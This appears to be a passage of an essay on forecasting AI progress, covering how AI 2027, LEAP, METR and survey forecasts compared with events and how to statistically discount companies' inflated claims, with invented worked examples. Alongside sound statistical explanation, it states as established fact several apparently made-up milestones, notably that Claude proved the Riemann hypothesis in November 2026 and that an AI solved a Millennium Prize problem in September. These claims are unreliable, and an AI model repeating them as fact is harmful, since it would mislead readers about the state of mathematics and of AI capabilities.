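In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared events with the predictions *AI 2027* had made for 2025, and found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. The scenario had placed the start of its takeoff at the beginning of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of the pace, 21 months become 32, which moves the start to late 2027. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved it to mid-2028.

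The 65 percent depends on how they counted. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58 to 66 percent, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75 percent. A graph published with the scenario had contained an error, so they could compare progress on METR's time horizon with either of two curves. Progress was at 66 percent of the pace on the mistaken curve and 104 percent on a corrected one. By July, with more data, their overall estimate had risen to about 75 percent.

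The November revision came mostly from METR's estimate of the pace at one company. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times wouldn't surprise it, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. Splitting the doubling multiplicatively gives the same figure (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4 at the ends of METR's range, and a speed-up of 1.2 would have been much less surprising.

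They then used several methods to estimate a date from that figure. Their model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7, gave a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that a company would prefer to its whole staff of human researchers, even the best in the world. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because the growth in between was slower than in the typical run. Extending the staff's self-reported speed-up gave mid-2028, and most of the other methods gave the second half of 2027. The forecasters also put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

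Sentinel, another forecasting group, revised its forecast in the same month, bringing its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026) in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. The article appeared nine days after the AI Futures update. If both groups were reacting to the same estimate from METR, the second revision adds little evidence beyond the first.

### Capabilities and economic effects

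People seem to underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how fast the economy will adopt it. Forecasts about mathematics fit the first half of that pattern. In December 2024, a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. LEAP's experts gave a 60 percent chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd, who was more bullish than most, gave a 7 percent chance by December 2027. An AI solved one in September 2026, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

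The second half of the summary holds up poorly:

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most LEAP panelists) | 5.7% |
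| OpenAI's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 (*AI 2027*) | October 2025 |
| Large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026 | None (most forecasters) | None |
| Time experienced programmers need with AI, early 2025 | 38 to 39% less (experts in the METR trial) | 19% more |

Revenue and use of AI at work both exceeded the forecasts. Revenue did so even on the lower figure in the accounting dispute over OpenAI, since almost $50 billion for OpenAI plus Anthropic's $65 billion in September comes to about $115 billion. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading developers by the end of 2026 may have been too high. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging help from AI rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August.

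People overestimated how much time AI saved, at least in early 2025. They were right about GDP and employment, but these change slowly and are easy to forecast, which is why the no-change rule did so well in the tournament. Most forecasts of a sharp rise in growth are for dates that have not yet arrived.

AI can also score well on tests and still have little economic effect. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin reports METR's rule of thumb for tasks at which AI succeeds half the time on average: it completes about a third of them every time, another third some of the time, and the rest never. A firm can rerun the AI on the middle third until it succeeds, but still needs people for the last third. The tasks are also clearly specified software work, the kind AI is best at.

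The accuracy of a forecast may depend more on its subject. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews the predictions for 2026 that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Most of the technical ones held up, such as chatbots turning into agents and the size of the largest training run in 2024, but most of the political, geopolitical and cultural ones did not. Forecasters can extend trends in computing power and test scores, but they have no comparable trend for what a parliament will do.

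### Wording and respondents

Forecasts go wrong for reasons unrelated to AI companies' claims, and the biggest may be the wording of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, but their median date for when machines could fully automate every occupation was 2116.

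The 69-year gap is hard to justify, because a machine that is better at every task should be able to do every job. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute the later date to the extra time businesses need to put the technology to use. But the survey's summary refers to occupations becoming "fully automatable", which concerns what machines could do, whether or not businesses use them. The respondents probably pictured different things when they read "tasks" and "occupations". Sarma and colleagues add that even with one definition, changing how the question is framed can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. For example, a survey can ask for the chance of an event by 2050 or for the year by which the event has an even chance of happening.

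LEAP asks some questions in a way that readers easily misunderstand. Its early report gave a 23 percent probability to a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030, but the panelists had predicted that 23 percent of *them* would pick that scenario in 2030 as the closest match to events. They would have given the same answer if they had been certain that opinion would split 23 to 77, even though there would then have been no chance of a majority calling progress rapid. The institute reworded the result after a reader objected, according to a note in *Introducing LEAP*.

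The panel's AGI forecast needs a similar qualification, because its median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert thought that 80 percent likely, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40 percent, and the overall chance reaches 50 percent only in the late 2050s. The institute's post also describes AGI in two ways, as AI that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals and as AI that outperforms the best human.

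Survey forecasts also depend on the analysts' choices. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that researchers must use judgment both in fitting a probability curve to each person's few answers and in combining the curves. If five people put the chance of some event by 2040 at 90, 60, 20, 5 and 0 percent, the average is 35 percent and the median is 20 percent, and either could be reported as the experts' view.

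People who choose to answer a survey may also differ from those who don't. If half of all researchers expect a milestone in 2035 and half in 2060, the average is 2047 or 2048. If the first half are twice as likely to reply, the survey's average will be 2043. Sandkühler and colleagues checked for this and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about the groups they could compare, but the check can't detect differences in opinion between similar people who did and didn't reply. Such differences probably matter more in surveys that anyone can join. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected 40 percent on FrontierMath by the end of that year, while Todd expected 32 percent a year later, which was still higher than most LEAP forecasts.

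### Copying and rewards

Copying matters because averaging can't remove errors that forecasters share. If ten people's forecasts each have a standard deviation of five years and their errors are independent, the error of the average has a standard deviation of 1.6 years. That figure rises to 3.7 years if the forecasters read the same posts and defer to the same colleagues enough that any two errors have a correlation of 0.5. LEAP may encourage copying slightly, since panelists who are asked what the panel will think have to guess at the others' opinions.

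Rewards can lead forecasters to give predictions that are bolder or more conventional than what they believe. Suppose 100 people forecast an event whose real chance is 30 percent, and a prize goes to the best score. Someone who says 30 percent like everyone else will have to share the prize, while someone who says 100 percent will win it outright 30 percent of the time. Public commentary works a little like such a contest, because people remember whoever predicted the event correctly. Inside an institution, analysts often have the opposite incentive to stay close to the consensus, since an analyst who is wrong along with everyone else rarely gets the blame. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting organisations be independent of the companies whose progress they predict, which would remove one motive for bold dates but would not change the incentives described here.

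### Do forecasters overreact to new models?

Opinion about AI changes more sharply than the technology does. Wiblin recalls that in the autumn of 2025 many in the industry thought progress was stalling. OpenAI's GPT-5 had been in line with the trend, but the public saw it as a flop. In October the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop", but two months later, after trying newer ones, he called them a "powerful alien tool". Epoch AI's index of test scores kept rising at about the same pace throughout.

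More careful forecasters seem to have been steadier. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, revised his timeline that August based on the trend. He had thought progress that year might be very fast, with AI completing eight-hour tasks half the time by August, and that hadn't happened. But the length of task AI could complete half the time was doubling every 135 days, compared with about 185 in 2024 and 210 before that. This is only one forecaster's post, and there seems to be no systematic study of whether forecasters overreact to releases.

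Researchers could test whether forecasters overreact to new evidence by studying their successive revisions. If a forecaster uses all the evidence each time, nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision. Forecasters who overreact tend to reverse part of each revision, while those who underreact tend to revise again in the same direction. Kokotajlo's published dates moved later twice and then earlier three times, so three of the four follow-up revisions went in the same direction as the one before. That suggests underreaction, as do LEAP's time-horizon forecasts, which a new model nearly overtook within weeks. But five revisions of changing milestones are weak evidence. The Metaculus question that Andrews and Farboodi used to sort model releases has a much longer record, and researchers could check whether its date tends to reverse part of its initial move in the months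 after a release.

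## How to correct a forecast for inflated claims

A forecaster who knows that a company exaggerates still has to decide what to do with its next claim. Discarding the claim in effect assumes that the exaggeration could be any size, and taking it at face value assumes that there is none. Statisticians have developed methods between these extremes, mostly for medical research, where many of the available studies are flawed.

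### A worked update

Suppose a forecaster estimates that an AI tool raises programmers' productivity by 10 percent, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The firm that sells the tool then claims 30 percent. Outsiders who checked the firm's past claims found them too high by an average of 12 points, with a standard deviation of 8 points. All these numbers are invented.

The forecaster first subtracts 12 from 30, which gives a corrected reading of 18. The next step is to average this reading with the earlier estimate of 10, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. The weight on the reading is

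25 / (25 + 64) = 25/89 ≈ 0.28,

where 25 and 64 are the squares of the two standard deviations. The new estimate is 10 + 0.28 × (18 − 10), or about 12.2 percent, and its standard deviation is 4.2. If the forecaster had used the same weight but forgotten to subtract the 12 points, the estimate would have been 15.6.

An independent test then finds a gain of 14 percent, with a standard deviation of 4. Its variance is 16 and that of the current estimate is about 18, so the test gets a weight of 18/34, or 0.53:

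| Evidence so far | Exaggeration subtracted | Exaggeration left in |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster's earlier estimate | 10 | 10 |
| Firm's claim of 30 | 12.2 | 15.6 |
| Independent test result of 14 | 13.2 | 14.8 |

The test roughly halves the error the uncorrected claim introduces. The 12-point discount can be fairly rough, because each point of error in it moves the estimate by only about 0.28 points before the test and 0.13 points after. The discount's accuracy matters more when a firm exaggerates by a steady amount. If the standard deviation of the exaggeration were 2 instead of 8, the claim would get a weight of 0.86, and most of any error in the discount would pass into the estimate.

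Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, give the standard version of this method. They shift each study's result by its expected bias, and widen its margin of error because the exact size of the bias is unknown. They distinguish a lack of rigour, where a study measures its own subject badly, from a lack of relevance, where its subject differs from the question at hand. A staff survey at an AI company can have both problems, since employees may overestimate how much AI speeds up their work and are unlike programmers elsewhere.

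The method was first used on eight studies of an injection for pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood, which protects their later babies from a blood disease. Only one of the studies was a randomised trial. Four assessors judged the likely size of each bias in each study. The correction raised the estimated benefit by about 10 percent, because some flaws had hidden part of the effect. It also almost tripled the estimate's variance, and the study that had looked most precise lost the most precision. Corrections for AI claims can also go upwards. In METR's second productivity trial, for example, developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so a forecaster should raise its result.

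### Estimating how much a speaker exaggerates

The worked update needs an average exaggeration and a standard deviation, which a forecaster can estimate from the speaker's record:

1. List every past claim that named a quantity and a date, before looking up how any of them turned out.
2. Find a later measurement of each quantity by someone who doesn't work for the speaker.
3. Subtract the measurement from the claim, then take the average and standard deviation of the differences.
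4. Increase the variance if there are only a few claims.

The order of the first two steps matters because people remember spectacular failures and successes better than ordinary claims. The last step allows for error in the average itself. If the 12 points came from only four claims, the variance would be 64 + 64/4 = 80 instead of 64, and the estimate after the firm's claim would be 11.9 instead of 12.2.

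If a speaker has no track record, the forecaster has to estimate the bias by judgment. Turner and colleagues asked their assessors to mark a range they thought was twice as likely to contain the true bias as to miss it. Half the width of that range is roughly the standard deviation.

Subtracting a fixed number works only if the exaggeration doesn't grow with the claim. Suppose a firm has claimed gains of 20 and 40 percent when the real gains were 10 and 20. Its average exaggeration is 15 points, so a forecaster who subtracts 15 from its next claim of 60 gets 45. But the firm's past claims were twice the real gains, so 30 is a better estimate. Turner and colleagues treat additive and proportional bias separately.

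With enough past claims, the forecaster can fit a straight line that predicts the outcome from the claim. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of fifty years of research, describes this approach, which the economists Granger and Ramanathan recommended in 1984. The line's constant corrects for a fixed bias and its slope for a proportional one. If the real gains behind the firm's past claims averaged 10 percent with a standard deviation of 5, the line in the example would be 3.8 + 0.28 × claim, which again gives 12.2 for a claim of 30. The line already includes the pull towards 10, so the forecaster shouldn't average its result with the earlier estimate again.

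A correction based on a speaker's past claims fails mainly when the speaker's reliability changes. Li found that firms' talk about AI predicted their hiring before 2019 but much less afterwards, so a reader who learned to trust such talk in 2018 would have trusted it too much in 2023. Using only recent claims helps, but Wang and colleagues warn that estimates from a short window are noisy. A forecaster can also watch for events that change a speaker's incentives, such as a company's plan to list its shares.

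Todd found that developments company leaders predicted in six months took six to 18 months to arrive. This gives a rough multiplier of one to three for their predicted waiting times. Nobody has shown that the same multiplier holds for predictions two or three years ahead, which matter most for forecasts of very advanced AI.

### Keeping the part of a price jump that lasts

A forecaster can correct a jump in share price by counting only the gain that remains after the excitement has passed. This requires the date of the announcement, daily prices for the company and a benchmark, and a set of similar past announcements. The measurement window should open before the news could have leaked. The forecaster calculates the abnormal return for each past announcement over the first few days and again after 30 to 60 trading days, then averages each figure across the set. Dividing the second average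 by the first gives the fraction of a jump that usually lasts, which the forecaster can apply to a new jump on the day it happens.

The correction depends heavily on which past announcements the forecaster picks. Firms that took blockchain names kept about 11 percent of their first jump after 30 days. Companies on the big American exchanges that announced blockchain investments kept about a third, and those with advanced projects kept 56 percent. A new jump of 20 points would therefore shrink to about 2, 7 or 11 points.

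One company's later price is a poor substitute for the average. If a share's daily abnormal return has a standard deviation of 3 points, chance alone moves the cumulative return by about 16 points over 30 trading days, which could easily hide or imitate a reversal. Andrews and Farboodi's study of bond yields compared AI releases with random dates and with other scheduled events, including Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences and government bond auctions. A forecaster should worry if prices move as much around those comparison dates as around AI news.

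A stock-price gain can also last even when the claims behind it are inflated. Dot-com firms kept their gains for at least 120 trading days because the boom continued, so a forecaster in 1999 who judged gains by whether they lasted would have estimated that nearly all of the jump was justified. Even a lasting gain reflects only expected profits, so it is much more useful for forecasting AI companies' revenue or spending than for forecasting what their models will be able to do.

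### Replacing talk with costly action

For ordinary firms, a forecaster can ignore the claim and look for what the firm would have had to do if the claim were true. A firm that develops its own AI needs specialists and may file patents. The forecaster can collect records of AI specialists and patents for the firm and its competitors, measure how each firm's records change over time, and use those changes instead of changes in how much the firms talk about AI.

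Li's results support the substitution, since the share of AI staff ("walk") predicted AI patents up to eight quarters ahead. Li also built a narrower measure by matching the inventors named on AI patents with employees' profiles, and found similar evidence of AI washing. This measure is harder to inflate because getting a patent takes more than rewriting a résumé. Wen and Guo add job advertisements, research spending and government procurement records that show purchases of computing equipment.

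Wen and Guo argue that word counts will become less reliable anyway, because companies can use AI to rewrite their reports until the counting software no longer flags them. Some companies also write cautiously in legal filings and make their boldest claims in videos and at investor events. Staff and patents are harder to disguise, but they have weaknesses of their own:

- They miss firms that buy AI from others, which is probably how most firms now use it.
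- They arrive late. Li dated patents by filing but could count only those issued by the end of 2023, so recent inventions that were still waiting for approval would be missing.
- Firms can fake them if the reward is big enough. Suppose investors would pay 2 percent more in a $300 million share sale if the firm had a dozen AI specialists. Hiring them for a year at $300,000 each would cost $3.6 million and bring in $6 million.

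An action is good evidence that a firm has real AI only if it costs such a firm much less than it costs a firm without real AI. Otherwise both kinds of firm will take the action once investors begin to reward it.

For the leading AI developers, the most useful records are private. Sarma and colleagues call for standard indicators that outsiders could track regularly. These include the share of code changes and experiments that AI agents complete, the number of experiments a company completes, the ways its AI agents fail, and *effective compute*, which combines computing power with improvements in how efficiently software uses it. Some of these would be easier to inflate than others. A company can raise the AI share of its code without finishing anything sooner, but inventing a consistent record of failures across thousands of experiments would be harder. Sarma and colleagues suggest research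 on how companies could report such figures without revealing secrets.

### Weighting forecasters by record and interests

The obvious way to combine several people's forecasts of the same thing is to give more weight to those who have been more accurate. In 1969 Bates and Granger proposed weights inversely proportional to past squared errors. If one forecaster's squared errors have averaged 4 and another's 16, the first gets a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2. The method requires a scored record for each person, ideally on the same questions.

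In practice, weighting forecasts by their past records often does no better than taking a plain average. Wang and colleagues call this the "forecast combination puzzle". In the M4 competition, a large contest between forecasting methods, an equal-weight average of several methods came third for yearly data. The usual explanation is that the weights are estimates, and a short record makes them so noisy that the resulting errors exceed the gain from better weighting.

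Records of AI forecasts are very short. State of AI Report's *Predictions* grades the publication's annual predictions since 2018. It lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, or 57 percent with half credit for the partial ones. Yearly scores range from 44 to 75 percent, but each year has only six to ten predictions. With ten, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, so most of the variation between years could be luck. The publisher also grades its own predictions, and the percentage doesn't account for their difficulty. Anyone can score well by predicting that nothing unusual will happen, so a fair comparison requires forecasters to answer the same questions.

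A sensible compromise is to start with equal weights and move them only part of the way towards those the record suggests. The weights should also differ by subject. The State of AI Report's predictions were more accurate about the technology and the companies building it than about dealmakers and governments, and Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions showed a similar pattern.

Grouping forecasters by financial interest can keep the largest group from dominating the average. Suppose six employees of AI companies expect a milestone in 2027, two academics expect it in 2035 and two independent forecasters expect it in 2031. The plain average is about 2029. Averaging within each group first, then across the groups, gives 2031, because the six employees, who share an employer or the same kind of stock options, no longer count as six separate opinions. Economists have used a similar method, grouping forecasts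 by past performance and averaging within each group first.

Grouping also has a drawback, because employees may expect earlier dates after seeing models that nobody else has seen. In recent years, people who expected fast progress have usually been closer to the truth. Someone's interest shows the direction in which they might be wrong, but only their record can show whether they are wrong and by how much. A forecaster who has a record for the interested group should therefore subtract its measured bias and otherwise leave its weight unchanged.

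### Tests agreed in advance

The worked update gave the independent test a weight of 0.53 and the firm's claim a weight of 0.28, but independent tests are scarce. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 AI models. For 98.2 percent of the pairings of a model with a test, only one organisation had reported a score. Where several had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the paper's 5 percent threshold in 51.9 percent of cases. These differences may come from different test settings rather than inflated claims. Readers usually can't tell which, because 96.5 percent of results lacked at least one of the settings needed to repeat the test.

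Even an independent test can mislead if the tester chooses what to report after seeing the results. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, lists ways a developer can make its system look better, such as publishing only its best tests, testing on questions from the training data, or making only favourable comparisons. Drug companies once hid unfavourable trials in similar ways, and most countries now require them to register their methods before a trial starts. *PREP-Eval* proposes that AI testers likewise register their goals, design and analysis plan in advance, and later explain any departure from them.

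*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of four AI systems on ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, so no system could have learned the answers. The contributors agreed not to work for AI companies from March to September. The four mathematicians who run the project announced the entry rules in March and ran the systems themselves in late May, giving each one 24 hours and no human help. About 30 experts then graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. The project disclosed that it had accepted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was flawless or needed only minor corrections.

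The score of seven out of ten combines the results of four systems, so like any best-of-several score it can overstate what one system can do, though Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported that the best system got six or seven basically right by itself. The organisers had tried the problems beforehand on several public models, which solved none of them. The test therefore shows what AI could do with problems chosen to be hard for it, and a forecaster shouldn't read 70 percent as the success rate on typical research questions.

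The test's rules also limited entry to models that the public could use. This kept the test transparent but excluded the internal OpenAI model that had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture that same month. Nature reported that the systems fell short of top mathematicians, which was a fair description of the public models of late May but a poor guide to what AI would prove by November. A forecaster should record the date and the excluded systems alongside every test result.

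Testers can also commit to a test before a model comes out, to keep developers from preparing for it and themselves from adjusting it until they like the result. Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers register an experiment and a list of eligible models, then run the experiment on the first eligible model released afterwards. They designed this method for studies that use language models to sort or label data, but it would also suit capability tests. The questions would have to stay secret until the model's release, because the method fails if the developer trains on them.

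Forecasters also need a way to tell whether a tester is independent. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites one attempt at a standard, AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for third-party testing that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025.

### Several signals with the same mistake

Forecasters often feel safer when two or three signals agree. How much safer they should feel depends on whether the signals share errors. Take two signals that each have an error variance of 64, like the firm's claim in the worked update. If their errors are independent, their average has a variance of 32. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the covariance between them is 0.75 × 64 = 48, and the variance of the average is

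(64 + 64 + 2 × 48) / 4 = 56.

The second signal has reduced the variance by an eighth instead of a half. For n signals with the same variance σ² and the same correlation ρ between any two, the variance of the average is σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), so adding more signals helps less and less:

| Correlation between errors | Two signals | Ten signals | Unlimited signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 6.4 | 0 |
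| 0.25 | 40 | 20.8 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 35.2 | 32 |
| 0.75 | 56 | 49.6 | 48 |

With a correlation of 0.75, any number of signals is worth no more than 1.33 independent ones (64/48). *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) studies the general case and describes the upper limits on precision as "remarkably low". *Models for potentially biased evidence in meta-analysis using empirically based priors* (Welton et al., 2009) derives a similar limit on what any number of flawed medical trials can add when their average bias is uncertain.

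Suppose that in the worked example 100 firms with the same record all claim 30 percent, and the forecaster corrects each claim to 18. If the forecaster treats the claims as independent, the estimate moves from 10 to 17.8. If the claims have a correlation of 0.75, it should move to 12.7, only slightly further than one claim moved it. *Do small studies add up?* recommends building in this limit with a bias term for the whole literature. The first weak study then raises confidence a little, later ones raise it by a limited amount in total, and one good study that disagrees can outweigh them all.

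Nobody knows the correlation between the signals, and according to *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, the combined result is quite sensitive to it. Wang and colleagues report that forecasts combined without regard to correlation have usually been more accurate than forecasts whose weights took it into account. The formula for the best weights shows why. Take two signals with variances of 64 and 16. If their correlation is 0.25, the noisier one should get a weight of about 0.13. At 0.5 it should get no weight, and at 0.75 it should get −0.25, so the forecaster should move away from it. A modest error in the estimated correlation can therefore lead a forecaster to treat evidence for a claim as evidence against it.

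A forecaster can avoid this by leaving correlation out of the weights and using it only to judge how uncertain the average is. Even a rough guess such as 0.5 prevents the worst overconfidence, which comes from assuming zero correlation.

The most practical way to find shared errors is to trace each signal to its source. Three forecasts that all start from Anthropic's staff survey should count as roughly one. Forecasts can also share errors because people have influenced each other. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) models experts who see some of their colleagues' forecasts before reporting their own. Suppose three people privately expect a milestone in 2028, 2032 and 2036, and the second and third each move halfway towards the first. They report 2028, 2030 and 2032, so the average is 2030 instead of 2032, and the first person's view has two-thirds of the weight instead of one-third. Collecting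 forecasts before people discuss them prevents this, although it can't remove the influence of articles they have all read.

### The cost of overcorrecting

Forecasters can also discount claims too much. Someone who had watched Long Blockchain, Allbirds and the other renamed microcaps could reasonably have heavily discounted most announcements by such companies. But applying the same discount to the leading AI laboratories would have meant dismissing the unit distance proof in May 2026 and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

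A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a laboratory claims a gain of 30 percent, and its past claims have been right on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points. A forecaster who starts from the same estimate of 10 as before should move to 22.2. If the forecaster instead uses a discount of 25 points and a standard deviation of 8, both learned from microcaps, the estimate falls to 8.6. That would make sense for a firm that always added 25 points, because its claim of 30 would imply a real gain of only 5. With the honest laboratory, the forecaster would be lowering the estimate in response to a real advance.

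Forecasters don't need to discount a computer-checked proof for exaggeration, but they may still need to discount it for relevance, in Turner and colleagues' sense. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is certain evidence about what AI can do in mathematics and weaker evidence about other abilities, such as whether AI can run a software project. A sceptic who makes these two corrections separately can accept the result in full and still ask how far it carries over to other work.

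Some of the research that sceptics use to balance company claims is biased in the opposite direction. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined more than 18,000 academic papers that test language models. Among the papers that could be scored, the median one used a model 10.45 points behind the best available at the time, on an index from Epoch AI. That lag is about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year. Yet slightly more than half of the abstracts stated their conclusions as being about "AI" in general.

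A forecaster could correct for this by adding the missing points, but the size of the correction is uncertain. Only 18.4 percent of the papers with full text gave the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most dates. Among the 746 papers that did give a date and had a score for the model, the median gap was 3.52 points, a third of the headline figure. The researchers also point out that they didn't rerun any of the tests, so a better model might have failed in the same way. It is safest to treat such a paper as evidence about the model it tested.

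### When a discount carries over

A discount learned in one setting should work in another if the speakers have similar reasons to exaggerate and run similar risks of exposure, as in the reporting-bias model. Companies are therefore the wrong unit for this comparison, because a single laboratory makes claims of very different kinds:

| | Renamed microcap's plan | Laboratory's staff survey | Laboratory's computer-checked proof |
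|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from exaggerating | Selling shares during the jump | Funding, customers and recruits | Funding, customers and recruits |
| Who can check it | Almost nobody at first | Almost nobody outside | Anyone who can run the checking software |
| Time until exposure | Months or years | Possibly never | Days |

The survey, unlike the proof, resembles the microcap's plan in the ways that matter, so a forecaster has some reason to discount it heavily. Some discount should also carry over between companies that make the same kind of claim, such as two laboratories that both publish staff surveys.

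If a firm has a short record of its own, a forecaster can blend that record with the industry's. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that firms exaggerate by 12 points on average, that firms' own averages vary with a standard deviation of 6, and that a single firm's claims vary with a standard deviation of 8. One firm has made four claims that were only 2 points too high on average. The weight on its own record is 4 / (4 + 64/36), or about 0.69, so the forecaster should subtract about 5 points from its next claim. For a firm with no record, the forecaster should subtract the full 12 points and also give its claims less weight, because its own average exaggeration is unknown. The worked update would then give 11.6 instead of 12.2.

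The way to find out whether a discount transfers is to try it on claims that played no part in choosing it. The forecaster estimates the discount from one set of claims, applies it unchanged to a *held-out* set, and compares the squared errors with and without it. Here is an invented case in which the forecaster has learned the 12-point discount from ordinary firms' older claims:

| Held-out claims | Later measurements | Average squared error, no discount | Average squared error, 12 points off |
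|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary firms: 20, 30, 25, 40 | 15, 10, 16, 27 | 169 | 31 |
| Laboratories: 12, 20, 26, 35 | 14, 17, 25, 32 | 6 | 120 |

The discount works well on the firms' newer claims but makes the laboratories' claims 20 times less accurate. A forecaster who had tested it only on the firms' claims would not have discovered this problem.

The held-out claims should be later than the ones used to estimate the discount. If the forecaster splits claims from all years at random, claims from the same boom will fall on both sides, and the discount will look more reliable than it is. The discount will also be too small for claims that nobody has been able to check if outsiders can measure only the claims that companies were careful about.

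The test also needs enough claims. If exaggeration varies across claims with a standard deviation of 8 points, four claims give a standard error of 4, which is enough to distinguish an average exaggeration of 12 points from none. Distinguishing 12 points from 8 by even two standard errors takes about 16 claims, and a company may not make that many checkable claims before its incentives change.
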